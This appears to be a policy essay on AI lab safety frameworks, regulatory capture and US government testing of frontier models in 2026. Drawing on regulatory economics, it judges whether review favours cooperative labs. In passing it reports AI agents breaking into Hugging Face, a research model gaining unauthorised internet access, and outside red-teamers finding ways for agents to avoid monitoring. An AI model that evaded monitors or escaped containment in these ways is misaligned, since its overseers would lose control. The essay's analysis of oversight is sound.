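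In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 companies' safety frameworks, which set out how each company promises to identify and manage catastrophic risks. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

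Most of the frameworks gave no executive clear responsibility for risk, and all 12 companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Many of the promises leave companies room to decide later, with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". A low grade therefore means that outsiders have little to hold the company to, though it doesn't prove careless practice.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. Most leading labs already have one, so an official who rewarded labs simply for having a framework would reward most of them regardless of its quality.

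### Whether labs close to government score lower

Companies with the best official relationships seem at first to score better on the White House commitments, the opposite of what might be expected if closeness to government led to neglect. Wang and colleagues found that companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. The top six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which all signed in the first round in July 2023. They are also the only graded companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. If the ranking were random, the chance that these six would take the top six places would be 1 in 8,008.

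The pattern is real, but the size and business of the six companies are a more likely explanation than closeness to government. All six are large and develop their own advanced models, so they have more to report and more staff to report it. Palantir and Scale AI, which also do a lot of government work, scored lower than all six and got zero for protecting model weights. However, Palantir's main business is not developing models, so the commitment to protect weights may not have suited it.

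Good safety work may also bring a company closer to government. The White House had reason to approach the leading developers first, and some of them already had safety teams. In that case, high grades and early signatures would have the same cause, and neither would be evidence of how a lab responds to rewards.

Anthropic's top grade for its safety framework is also hard to interpret. Stelling and colleagues published their grades in December 2025, when Anthropic was still close to the government. The company was on poor terms with the Pentagon for most of 2026, but the grade predates that break, so it isn't evidence that a lab out of favour takes more care.

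Both gradings came before the export controls and the secret review framework of 2026, so they can't show how labs responded to those measures. They do count against the claim that government ties and weak safety commitments always go together.

### Anthropic's dropped commitments

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if rivals carried on. The Next Web reported that critics cited this decision in November, when the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling the company unsafe. It is the clearest recent case of a leading lab weakening a safety promise, and the promise could have been very expensive to keep.

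Anthropic probably didn't adjust its safety policy to please officials. Hegseth gave it his ultimatum in the same month, which might suggest a political motive, but Anthropic rejected the ultimatum. If it had wanted to please officials, it would probably have started with the restrictions they were complaining about.

Competition is a better explanation. A lab that pauses alone may lose customers and researchers to its rivals, and if those rivals are less careful, the pause may not make the world safer. This argument is convenient for any lab that wants to keep going, but it does not depend on who is in office. Stelling and colleagues found similar reasoning in several other companies' frameworks, which measure risk relative to what competitors do. This could allow all of them to lower their standards together.

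The law may have contributed too. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation. A company that makes weaker promises in its framework is less likely to violate them. Legislators who want firm commitments may therefore have to specify some of them, instead of enforcing whatever companies write.

Dropping the commitments is also not proof that Anthropic reduced its safety work. It could have kept the same staff and tests while giving itself more freedom to continue after bad results. That would still matter, because safety tests are of limited use if no result would make the lab stop.

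### OpenAI's pauses and outside testers

OpenAI interrupted its work for safety reasons at least twice in 2026, although it had a Pentagon contract for most of that year. Axios reported that in August the company announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a broader pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

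Pauses like these set a lab back in a close race, and a lab that had abandoned safety for politics would be unlikely to accept them. But OpenAI paused in response to failures. The August pause came a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and the September pause followed another containment failure. The pauses show that OpenAI would stop after something had gone wrong, but it would be more reassuring if the company had done enough safety work to prevent the failures.

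OpenAI also let two outside researchers, one from METR and one from the safety group Redwood Research, spend three weeks examining how it monitors its own AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when their work began. It now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, according to its own *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026).

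Giving outsiders access improved safety in this case, because they found a specific gap and the company closed it. The case also shows the limits of public grades. OpenAI had scored highest on the White House commitments, but a grader could not have learned from its public documents whether monitoring inside the company worked.

Politics may have encouraged these improvements. After the break-in, OpenAI had reason to fear lawsuits and new laws, and visible safety work was one way to reduce that threat. A lab that wants to satisfy officials will do more for safety if they ask for it. The lab model in the previous section implies the same result when reviewers care about safety and can detect it.

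Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's conduct closely matches its political standing. Anthropic weakened a promise while resisting the government, and OpenAI paused training while supplying the Pentagon. The rewards of 2026 also can't have caused the broader weakening of commitments, because it began before them. Stelling and colleagues had found several examples by December 2025, six months before the government first took a lab's models off the market.

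## Whether cooperation brings faster or softer review

Reviewers may go easier on a cooperative lab even if its safety work has not changed. This can be sensible, because a review body with few staff does more good by focusing on the firms most likely to cause harm. It can also be a favour to firms that officials like or depend on. Regulators of pollution, medicines and workplaces have faced this choice for decades, and researchers have measured what cooperative firms got from them.

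### The case for going easier on trusted firms

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) makes the best-known case for rewarding cooperation. It advises a regulator to start with persuasion, punish a firm that cheats, and forgive it once it complies again, a strategy game theorists call tit for tat. Persuasion takes much less of a regulator's resources than punishment. Mine inspectors who prosecute every breach, for example, spend more time in court than in mines. Constant punishment also antagonises managers who want to do the right thing. But firms that care only about money will exploit a regulator who relies on persuasion alone.

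Cooperation can also give inspectors better information. Braithwaite watched inspections of coal mines and nursing homes. Staff often took an inspector aside to point out dangers that head office had refused to pay to fix, but inspectors who behaved like police officers learned little.

An example with invented numbers shows when tit for tat works. Suppose complying costs a trusted firm 2 a year and cheating costs nothing. If the regulator catches the firm cheating, it inspects heavily the next year, when complying costs 5. Cheating once saves 2 now but costs an extra 3 later, so a firm that expects to deal with the regulator again should comply. But if the regulator catches only half of all cheats, the expected extra cost falls to 1.5, and cheating saves more than it costs. A firm that will never deal with the regulator again also gains by cheating. AI labs will probably submit many more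 models, so they have reason to protect their reputation, but it is less certain that reviewers would notice if a lab cheated.

When persuasion fails, Ayres and Braithwaite want the regulator to climb an "enforcement pyramid". In their example the steps are persuasion, a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and permanent loss of the licence. Most cases should end at the base, but only if firms believe that the regulator will escalate. The regulator needs a top sanction severe enough to stop a stubborn offender, as well as milder ones. If an agency's only power is to close a business, firms know it can rarely use that power, because closure is out of proportion to most offences.

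In 2026 the Commerce Department's testers of frontier models could only persuade labs, while the department itself could take a model off the market, as it did to Anthropic in June. American review had little between these two options. The June action made the threat of removal believable, but such a threat encourages safety only if labs expect officials to use it against unsafe conduct and not against companies they dislike.

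Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that working closely with firms can lead to capture. They proposed including outside groups, such as trade unions and consumer associations, in the process. In *Responsive regulation*, a later summary of the theory, Braithwaite argues that without a third party, money will capture and corrupt regulation. The secrecy of the White House framework leaves outside groups little chance to take part.

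In earlier research, Braithwaite and a colleague classified 96 Australian agencies by how they enforced the law. One group, which included the central bank, had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. Firms may have behaved well because they feared those powers, or the agencies may have become too lenient. The research did not measure how well the agencies achieved their goals, so it could not determine which explanation was right.

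### Who gets faster approval

Decker (2003), in *Corporate Environmentalism and Environmental Statutory Permitting*, studied how long American agencies took to issue permits for new sources of air pollution and new industrial discharges into water. Plants and firms with fewer past violations got permits for major projects sooner. Voluntary cuts in pollution helped only with permits for new plants, which had no compliance record yet. For changes to existing plants, officials looked mainly at whether the plant had obeyed the law.

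The officials used results where they had them and voluntary effort where they did not, which is a reasonable way to reward firms. A young AI lab is in a similar position to a new plant, so reviewers may give its voluntary gestures more weight than they deserve. Waiting times also varied with local unemployment, so a firm's environmental record was not the only factor.

Research on medicines shows how a firm's reputation can affect how quickly regulators review its products. *Firm Characteristics and the Speed of FDA Approval* (Olson, 1997) examined applications that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed between 1990 and 1992. After allowing for differences between the drugs, Olson found that firms got faster reviews if they were less diversified and did more research for their size. Her explanation is that reviewers treat these characteristics as signs of a good application, and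 so worry less about approving a dangerous or useless drug.

Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, showed mathematically that an honest regulator would favour firms it knows, even if every firm were equally safe and had the same political influence. In his model, reviewers update their estimate of a drug's danger as test results arrive. Approving a bad drug would permanently damage their reputation, so they wait until the estimated danger is low enough, and they require a lower estimate when they are less certain.

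Let s be the variance in danger among one firm's drugs, and σ² the noise in the test results. If reviewers already know how careful the firm is, their uncertainty after t months of testing is

1 / (1/s + t/σ²)

If they know nothing about the firm, they must replace s with s + 1. It follows that they need an extra

σ² / (s(s + 1))

months of testing before they are as sure about the unknown firm's drug as they were about the familiar firm's drug at the start. With s = 1 and σ² = 4, this is two months. The unknown firm waits longer even though nobody has lobbied and the reviewers are unbiased.

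Carpenter also proved that a familiar firm with a worse safety record than average can get faster approval than an unknown firm, as long as its record is not too bad. His model implies that faster approval for large, established firms is not enough to show capture, although many economists had treated it as evidence of capture.

By the same formula, familiarity should matter less when each product differs greatly from the last. If s is 10 instead of 1, the unknown firm's extra wait falls from two months to about a day. New frontier models can have dangerous abilities that earlier ones lacked, so reviewers may learn little about a lab's next model from its history. Knowing a lab's staff and procedures could still save time on paperwork, but it would be a poor reason to shorten the tests.

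*Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) tested these ideas on 766 drugs submitted to the FDA between 1979 and 2000. After 15 months, the agency had approved more than 40% of the largest firms' applications but only 15% of those from small firms. Familiarity, measured by the number of earlier applications, explained 30% to 55% of the large firms' advantage. A firm with about six more earlier applications than another could expect approval about three months sooner.

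Public pressure mattered too. The FDA reviewed drugs faster when the diseases they treated got more newspaper coverage, and it tended to approve the first drugs for a disease faster than those that followed. Pressure for new AIDS drugs, for example, fell considerably after the agency approved the first, AZT, in 1987. Reviewers of AI models might similarly hurry the review of the first model that helps banks and hospitals find flaws in their software, and take longer to review a rival's better version.

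There was little sign that lobbying helped. Firms that lobbied more seemed to get faster approval in some tests, but this link disappeared in tests that accounted for earlier applications, and it returned in only one of the fuller models. Foreign firms, which cannot donate to American campaigns, got approval about two months sooner than domestic ones.

This is fairly good evidence against the idea that large drug companies simply buy faster approval, but it has two weaknesses. The lobbying figures are from 1997 and 1998, although the drugs go back to 1979. Drug companies also usually lobby about laws and research funding, not individual approvals, so the results are weaker evidence of what an AI lab might gain by asking a senior official to help with a particular model.

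The advantage of familiar firms may not last. Olson (2000) found in *Regulatory Reform and Bureaucratic Responsiveness to Firms* that FDA reviewers responded less to differences among firms after the agency began charging companies for reviews.

### Who gets fewer inspections

A fast review can still be thorough, so studies of inspections are better evidence about leniency. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to join 33/50, a voluntary programme to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. The agency could not enforce these targets. It described participation as "enforcement neutral", meaning that firms would get no relief from normal enforcement for joining and no extra scrutiny for staying out.

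Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, found otherwise. They followed 319 manufacturing firms with 1,257 facilities from 1989 to 1995. They estimated that by the end of that period, joining the program had reduced inspections of a facility by 26% to 37%, depending on the statistical model, and the likelihood of enforcement action by 44%. Firms seem to have expected this, because those that had recently faced enforcement action were about 12 percentage points more likely to join.

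The EPA may have had good reason to inspect participants less often. Innes and Sam estimate that joining the programme led firms to cut their releases by more than 45% of their earlier average, mostly in the first year. Inspections hardly changed that year and fell afterwards, which is consistent with the EPA waiting for results. But the estimated fall in inspections already accounts for each facility's recent releases, so participants got some relief for belonging to the programme, beyond what their lower pollution would explain. That extra relief was justified only if they had also become better at obeying other rules.

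Researchers disagree about how much the programme reduced pollution. Firms that joined may have been planning cuts anyway, which Innes and Sam tried to correct for statistically. Khanna and Damon had earlier estimated the reduction at less than 19%. Vidovic and Khanna argued in 2007 that the reduction disappears after allowing for general trends over time, though Innes and Sam also allowed for trends and still found a large effect. If Vidovic and Khanna are right, the EPA inspected firms less in return for cuts that would have happened without the programme.

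Another EPA policy reduces fines for firms that promptly report and correct their own violations and take steps to prevent new ones. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that regulators shifted enforcement away from firms that reported themselves. Those firms then improved their compliance and environmental performance, so Toffel and Short concluded that the relief was warranted.

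The 2008 version of their paper reports a more qualified result. On average, facilities that promised to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinised them less. But Toffel and Short found strong evidence of these changes only at facilities with clean past records, and no evidence of either at facilities with worse records. Regulators seem to have considered a firm's history before trusting its promises.

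Firms also chose what to report, which limited how much officials could learn. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) examined disclosures under the EPA policy from 1994 to 1999 and found that more than 90% concerned failures in reporting and record-keeping. A firm could therefore earn goodwill by disclosing minor faults. An AI lab could do the same by reporting small paperwork errors. Reviewers would learn more about its honesty from whether it reported a problem serious enough to delay a release.

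Regulators can also keep trusting a company after its conduct gets worse. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) exempts workplaces with exemplary safety from routine inspections under its Voluntary Protection Programs. For *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the files of 30 participating sites where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. The files contained no record that the programme's staff acted after the deaths. One site had seven serious violations related to a death, and some sites stayed in the programme after they no longer counted as exemplary.

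According to Senator Murray's office, GAO also found that 12% of participating sites had injury or illness rates above their industry's, including one with a rate four times as high. OSHA's goal was for sites to have rates 50% below the industry average.

These figures do not prove that exempt workplaces were more dangerous than others, since a careful employer can have a fatal accident and most sites did not exceed their industry's rate. But OSHA could not show that the programme worked. GAO reported that OSHA had not assessed the effect on injuries, and that a study OSHA commissioned was unreliable because of poor design and low response rates. After the audit, the U.S. Department of Labor announced that OSHA would evaluate the programme and address the problems.

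Exempting an AI lab for its past performance would be even riskier, because its next model may be much more capable than the ones the exemption was based on.

### Performance, procedure and politics

The table sorts the evidence by what firms did to earn better treatment. It includes two cases from the previous section, the American bank rescue and dangerous industries in China.

| What earned the reward | Reward | What happened later |
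|---|---|---|
| **Performance:** few past violations (Decker) | Faster permits | Not studied |
| **Performance:** exemplary workplace safety (GAO) | No routine inspections | Some sites kept the exemption after deaths and serious violations |
| **Procedure:** joining a voluntary programme (Innes and Sam) | 26% to 37% fewer inspections by 1995 | Lower pollution, though researchers dispute the cause |
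| **Procedure:** reporting one's own violations (Toffel and Short) | Less scrutiny | Better compliance, with strong evidence only for facilities with clean records |
| **Procedure:** many earlier applications (Carpenter and colleagues) | Approval about three months sooner for six more applications | Not studied |
| **Politics:** lobbying by drug companies (Carpenter and colleagues) | No consistent advantage | Not studied |
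| **Politics:** bank directors who had worked for the Treasury or a regulator (Duchin and Sosyura) | Approval for aid 9.1 percentage points more likely | Worse returns at the most connected banks |
| **Politics:** former officials as executives in China (Fisman and Wang) | Apparent protection from safety rules | More than twice the death rate |

Rewards for procedure have the most mixed results. They seem to work when officials also check a firm's record, as with self-reporting, but their value is less clear when a firm can earn them just by joining a programme.

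Political influence had worse results in the bank rescue and in China than in drug approval. This may be because the FDA bases its decisions on clinical trials and faces public criticism if it approves a dangerous drug. A secret review of AI models lacks part of this protection, because outsiders cannot compare the decision with the evidence. This explanation is tentative, since the three cases differ in many other ways.

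### A test of later harms

A good way to separate earned trust from favour is to compare the harms firms cause after review. Firms that earned the reviewers' trust should cause fewer harms than others for the same amount of use, or at least no more. If the favoured firms cause more, the reviewers trusted the wrong firms.

This comparison alone cannot show why the reviewers made the mistake. In Carpenter's model, an honest regulator may approve a familiar firm's drug quickly despite a mediocre record. To detect political favour, researchers should compare firms with similar safety records and numbers of past submissions but different political standing. If the favoured firms got lighter reviews and then caused more harm, political favour would be the likely explanation. Lighter reviews without extra harm would still be unfair to rivals, but would be weaker evidence that the public had suffered.

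The measure of harm must not depend on how much reviewers find. Suppose two factories each commit ten violations a year, and inspectors find five at one but only two at the other, which they favour with fewer visits. The favoured factory will look safer in the official records, although both committed the same number of violations. Deaths are a better measure because they are much harder to miss.

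For AI models, the test would need these data:

- the date on which a lab submitted each model, including models that it later delayed, changed or withdrew;
- the depth of the review, such as the hours of testing, the access that testers had and the results they required;
- the lab's earlier safety record and number of past submissions;
- the lab's political standing before the review, including donations, lobbying and disputes with officials;
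- the date and conditions of release, and how widely people used the model;
- the harms and serious flaws that people outside the lab and the review body found afterwards.

Leaving out data on unreleased models can hide favouritism. When Carpenter and colleagues added drugs that the FDA had not approved to their sample, the estimated effect of a firm's sales on review time rose by more than 250%. Most earlier studies had included only approved drugs. A public list of cleared AI models would have the same gap, because it would omit labs that were still waiting or had given up.

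The small number of models is a bigger obstacle. If serious incidents followed 1% of releases by favoured labs and 2% of releases by others, researchers would need about 2,300 releases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The Commerce Department's testers had completed only a little over 40 evaluations by May 2026.

A more practical test would count more common events, such as dangerous abilities that reviewers missed or ways around a model's guardrails. If outsiders found such problems in 30% of one group's releases and 60% of the other's, about 40 releases in each group would be enough to detect the difference, though the true number would be higher because models from the same lab tend to share weaknesses. Researchers would also have to adjust for how hard outsiders had looked, since more people try to break a popular model.

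## How reviewers come to depend on the firms they review

Reviewers may go easy on a firm because they have learned from experience to trust it, as the FDA seems to have done with large drug companies. Even without any corruption, they can also go easy on a firm because they need something from it, such as information, goodwill or a future job. Reviewers also depend on the politicians above them, who may want something different from what the firm wants.

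### Concentrated gains and dispersed losses

Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that industries usually get the regulation they want, because each firm gains a lot from a favourable rule while each member of the public loses only a little. Suppose a lenient rule is worth $100 million to each of five companies and costs $5 to each of 200 million people. The public loses $1 billion, twice what the companies gain. But few people would spend an hour fighting over $5, whereas each company could spend $10 million on lobbying and still gain $90 million. A politician who blocked the rule would face determined opposition from the five companies and win few votes, since most voters would never hear of it. An essay in ProMarket (2021) traces part of this reasoning to the economist Mancur Olson, who explained why small groups organise more easily than large ones.

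Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-distance freight to them. Limits were looser in states where farmers had more trucks and where railway journeys were longer, which meant trucks competed less with trains. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. These two factors and road quality together explained about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

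His second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave weaker results, and more than half of the estimates were not statistically significant. This is thin support for his famous conclusion that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". Another essay in ProMarket praises the article but lists overclaiming first among its weaknesses.

Sam Peltzman offered a more flexible version in 1976, in which officials balance competing groups and do not always favour business (Laffont and Tirole, *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, 1988). He has also pointed out that rules which improve health or safety can still help large firms, because small rivals find the paperwork harder to afford. His examples are drug approval and the American banking rules of 2010 (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022).

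Peltzman's version seems to fit AI better than Stigler's. Although the labs are few and rich, and a catastrophe would harm people who have no lobbyists, some of the potential victims are well organised. Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Bessent, even though he does not oversee AI testing, and a source told Axios that companies running critical infrastructure trust him. The benchmark that Trump ordered in June measures hacking ability, the danger that banks and infrastructure companies have most reason to fear. Biological weapons threaten everyone but no industry in particular. Lobbying may not be why the benchmark focuses on hacking, though, since Mythos had just shown what AI could do in that area.

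Stigler also expected established companies to use regulation to keep out new rivals. The White House framework of August 2026 exempted open-weight models, some of which compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. If the leading closed labs had designed the review for their own benefit, they probably would not have exempted these competitors.

### The price of silence

Stigler was mainly concerned with the politicians who grant favours. Laffont and Tirole distinguished between the officials who examine a firm and the politicians who rely on their reports. In their model, a firm knows whether its costs are low, but Congress, which pays those costs, does not. An agency investigates and either learns the truth or learns nothing. Congress can verify any finding the agency reports, so the agency cannot invent one, but it can pretend to have found nothing. A firm with low costs profits when the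 agency does this, because Congress then pays it more than necessary.

In safety review, the hidden fact would be that a model is dangerous. Let G be what the lab gains if the reviewer conceals this. Suppose also that giving the reviewer a benefit worth $1 costs the lab $(1 + λ). The extra cost, λ, covers the risk of prosecution, the wastefulness of paying in favours instead of cash, and the reviewer's reluctance to betray the public. The most a reviewer can get for silence is therefore G/(1 + λ). If R is what the reviewer gains from reporting honestly, honesty pays only when

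R ≥ G/(1 + λ)

Suppose concealment would save a lab from a delay costing $30 million, and the lab must spend $3 for every $1 of value the reviewer receives. The lab can offer the reviewer at most $10 million in value, so an honest report must be worth at least that much to the reviewer. If tighter ethics rules raise the lab's spending to $10 for every $1 received, the necessary reward falls to $3 million. Halving the cost of the delay would also halve the necessary reward.

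Laffont and Tirole concluded that governments should respond to the threat of collusion by reducing what firms stand to gain or lose from the agency's decision. In their model this means giving the firm weaker incentives to cut its costs, so the threat costs the public money even if nobody takes a bribe.

If 1% of the value of a lab worth $965 billion depends on a review, almost $10 billion is at stake, as calculated earlier. Even if the lab had to spend $100 to give a reviewer $1 of benefit, it could offer the reviewer about $97 million, nearly ten times the yearly allocation of the Commerce Department's testing unit. This is a limit on what a lab could afford, not evidence that any lab has made such an offer. But no government could match that sum with bonuses for honesty, so governments have to rely on reviewers' integrity, criminal penalties and other ways of making silence less valuable.

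A tester's silence is worth less to a lab if another tester is likely to find the danger anyway. If a second tester would find it four times out of five, silencing the first is worth $6 million to the lab instead of $30 million, and the necessary reward falls from $10 million to $2 million. Britain's AI Security Institute already provides some of this second testing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found, and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported its own findings privately, but silencing it would not have kept those flaws hidden. Washington's request that labs test in the United States first could weaken this protection if it leaves British testers with less time.

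Firms can also offer officials things other than money. Laffont and Tirole list future jobs, friendly relationships and an absence of public criticism. A firm can also help elected politicians with influence over the agency, for example through campaign contributions, and so influence the reviewers without dealing with them.

### Information that only the labs have

The published version, *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991), adds that an interest group has more power when it benefits from the inefficient regulation that arises when politicians know much less than the industry. In 2010, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the term "information capture" for one way that firms exploit this knowledge gap. They can supply so much technical material that regulators struggle to process it and public-interest groups give up.

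AI testers have more reason to worry about getting too little information. A lab knows how it trained a model and what its own tests found, and the agreements with CAISI give the government no legal right to that information. The lab can also decide when testers get access to the model and for how long.

An honest tester might soften a report to protect future access. Suppose CAISI expects to test ten more models from a lab, and a harsh report would make the lab 20 percentage points more likely to withdraw. Issuing the report would lose CAISI two future tests on average. If the problem is minor, a cautious director might reasonably prefer to raise it in private. But the same reasoning applies to more serious problems, and a director could follow it even if the lab never made a threat.

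The export controls of June 2026 probably reduced this pressure, because a lab that refuses testing now has to consider what else the government might do. But the testers gained little power. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced it offline, but its evaluations had little influence on the decision. In that case, the lab had more to gain from persuading the commerce secretary or the White House than from persuading its testers.

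A small budget makes reviewers more dependent on the labs for expertise. ABC News reports that CAISI is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding ratios differ because Transformer includes $5 million a year that CAISI gets from a temporary loan. If a lab's safety researcher costs $1 million a year, as assumed earlier, CAISI's $10 million would pay for ten.

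A bill in the House of Representatives would raise the unit's funding to $20 million and write its functions into law. More money would help it check the labs' statements for itself. But the functions listed in the bill include managing voluntary agreements, so labs could still refuse access.

The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of three agencies responsible for the classified benchmark, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The Treasury, the second, knows about threats to banks but lacks the expertise to lead the government's response to AI. The National Security Agency, the third, has largely escaped deep cuts and has plenty of expertise in hacking. The government therefore depends less on the labs to judge the danger of hacking than to judge other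 dangers, such as how a model behaves when it works on its own.

### A shared outlook

Reviewers can also come to see problems as the industry does. In the volume Carpenter and Moss edited, James Kwak called this cultural capture and used it to help explain lax financial regulation before the 2008 crisis. He argued that regulators more readily accept the views of people who seem to belong to their own group, have higher status or move in the same social circles. Regulators influenced in this way may sincerely believe they are serving the public.

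CAISI's reputation for technical talent rests partly on people who came from the labs. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. People with this background know how labs train and test their models, so the agency depends less on what a lab chooses to tell it. They may also share the labs' assumptions about which dangers matter and which tests are convincing. An agency that hired nobody from the industry would avoid this problem but would find it harder to notice when a lab's evidence was weak.

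Reviewers who share a lab's outlook can still be strict. Someone who worked on safety at a lab may worry more about dangerous models than politicians do. The more likely problem is that testers and labs overlook the same dangers because they learned to look for the same things. It would be useful to check whether testers who came from a lab judge its models more leniently than their colleagues do, but no such comparison is public.

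### Working for a future employer

Firms often hire the officials who used to regulate them. Laffont and Tirole quote a former assistant defence secretary, J. Ronald Fox, who warned that military officers who controlled contractors too firmly might damage their chances of a second career. But a regulator can also attract employers by being tough and showing skill.

Incerti cites evidence of both leniency and toughness among officials whom private employers later hired. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners were more lenient towards firms that later hired them. DeHaan and colleagues (2015) studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, and found that private employers were more likely to hire the tougher ones.

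The difference may arise because the employers wanted different things. A company that applies for patents benefits directly from a generous examiner, but a law firm that defends clients against the SEC needs someone who knows how to win difficult cases, and a lenient record does not demonstrate that.

An AI lab might want both skill and leniency from a government tester. The lab employs people to find weaknesses in its models, so a tester who finds a clever way around a model's guardrails has shown a valuable skill. But the lab also wants to release the model on time. The tester could impress it by finding the flaw and then please it by agreeing that the flaw is not serious. To detect leniency, researchers should therefore look at how testers rate problems and what they recommend, as well as how many they find.

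Incerti's study of Japan shows how an agency can come to depend on the jobs its officials take after leaving. It covers all the first jobs that civil servants reported taking after leaving government between 2009 and 2019. About half, 6,314 of 12,440, were at nonprofits or public corporations rather than private firms. Nonprofits with former officials in senior positions received more valuable government contracts. One forestry foundation, for example, hired 41 people from the agriculture ministry and won 305 contracts from it, worth over 2.5 billion yen.

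Incerti argues that ministries deliberately create these careers. Japanese civil servants earn much less than they could elsewhere, and the promise of a good job later helps recruit them. The head of the British government's legal department has defended the revolving door for the same reason. Stigler advised rewarding regulators on a basis unrelated to their services to the industry, and promising them a later job in that industry does the opposite.

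Private companies in Japan also seem to gain from hiring officials. Two to three years after their first such hire, they held about 3 billion yen more in government loans than similar companies, though the difference disappeared by the fifth year. The gains came from hiring finance and economy ministry officials. When Incerti matched companies over a longer period before the hire, the overall pattern was similar but no longer statistically significant. A loan is also easier to give as a favour than a finding that a dangerous product is safe, so the study is better evidence about careers than about safety review.

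Government testing units compete with the labs for the same few specialists. If they cannot match the labs' pay, they may attract recruits partly because a few years of government work would lead to a job at a lab. The whole unit would then have a reason to stay on good terms with its staff's future employers. Japan bars officials for two years from joining organisations they directly oversaw, which reduces this problem but also makes the government job less attractive.

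The best-known moves in American AI testing were from AI labs to the testing unit. Christiano came from OpenAI, and Collin Burns, who was director for four days, came from Anthropic. Neither resembles a patent examiner who pleases a future employer. ABC News reports departures from the testing unit but does not say where people went. Without information on their later jobs and the reviews they worked on, nobody can repeat the patent study for AI.

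### Orders from the White House

These ties could pull testers towards the labs, but the White House was also tightening its control over the testers. Transformer reported that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government implemented Trump's executive order. CAISI could still test models and share its results within the government.

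The report linked the directive to growing concern that people might misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed the report, includes a White House spokeswoman's reply that the president's AI agenda is a "whole-of-government effort" to which many agencies contribute.

Secrecy makes sense for some findings, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals do the same. But it is harder to justify for every report, since officials could have withheld the dangerous details and published the rest. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He pointed out that its public research had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek,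 which helped American businesses avoid them.

The official reason also weakened over time. The White House finalised its framework on 3 August, but the Associated Press found in November that the unit was still not publishing. Agencies may have needed longer to put the order into practice. Members of Congress started asking in August why the reports had stopped. In Laffont and Tirole's model, Congress can control an agency only if it learns what the agency has found, so the end of public reports reduced that control.

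The unit also lost its director when Chris Fall, who had replaced Burns, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of its parent institute has since served as acting director as well. An acting director with another full-time job has less time to resist pressure from either side.

The three CAISSI officials whom the White House planned to move in October were to report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy. According to Reuters, a White House official said the unit's leadership needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI, citing coordination problems with the Commerce Department. This explanation is plausible, since better access might have given the testers' evidence more weight in June.

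The November Associated Press story about staff reporting informally to a White House office, carried by ABC News, relied on two anonymous former officials. Some people welcomed the arrangement because it might bring the unit more influence and money. Critics feared that officials would alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, but said that Trump had set up his Super Intelligence Force to lead AI policy and had asked his science advisers for a report on the risks.

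If a published order moved the unit to the White House, Congress would know whom to hold responsible for a changed finding. Informal reporting is worse in this respect, because the Commerce Department remains responsible on paper while someone else may be giving the instructions.

### Whether political control leads to capture

These events look more like political control than capture by the industry. Officials ordered the halt to publication, and there is no public evidence that a lab asked for it. OpenAI had called for CAISI to be strengthened a week before the halt became public, and American labs lost published comparisons that showed their Chinese rivals' weaknesses. But the events do not yet amount to politicised review, because there is no public evidence that a lab's standing with officeholders changed how the unit tested its models.

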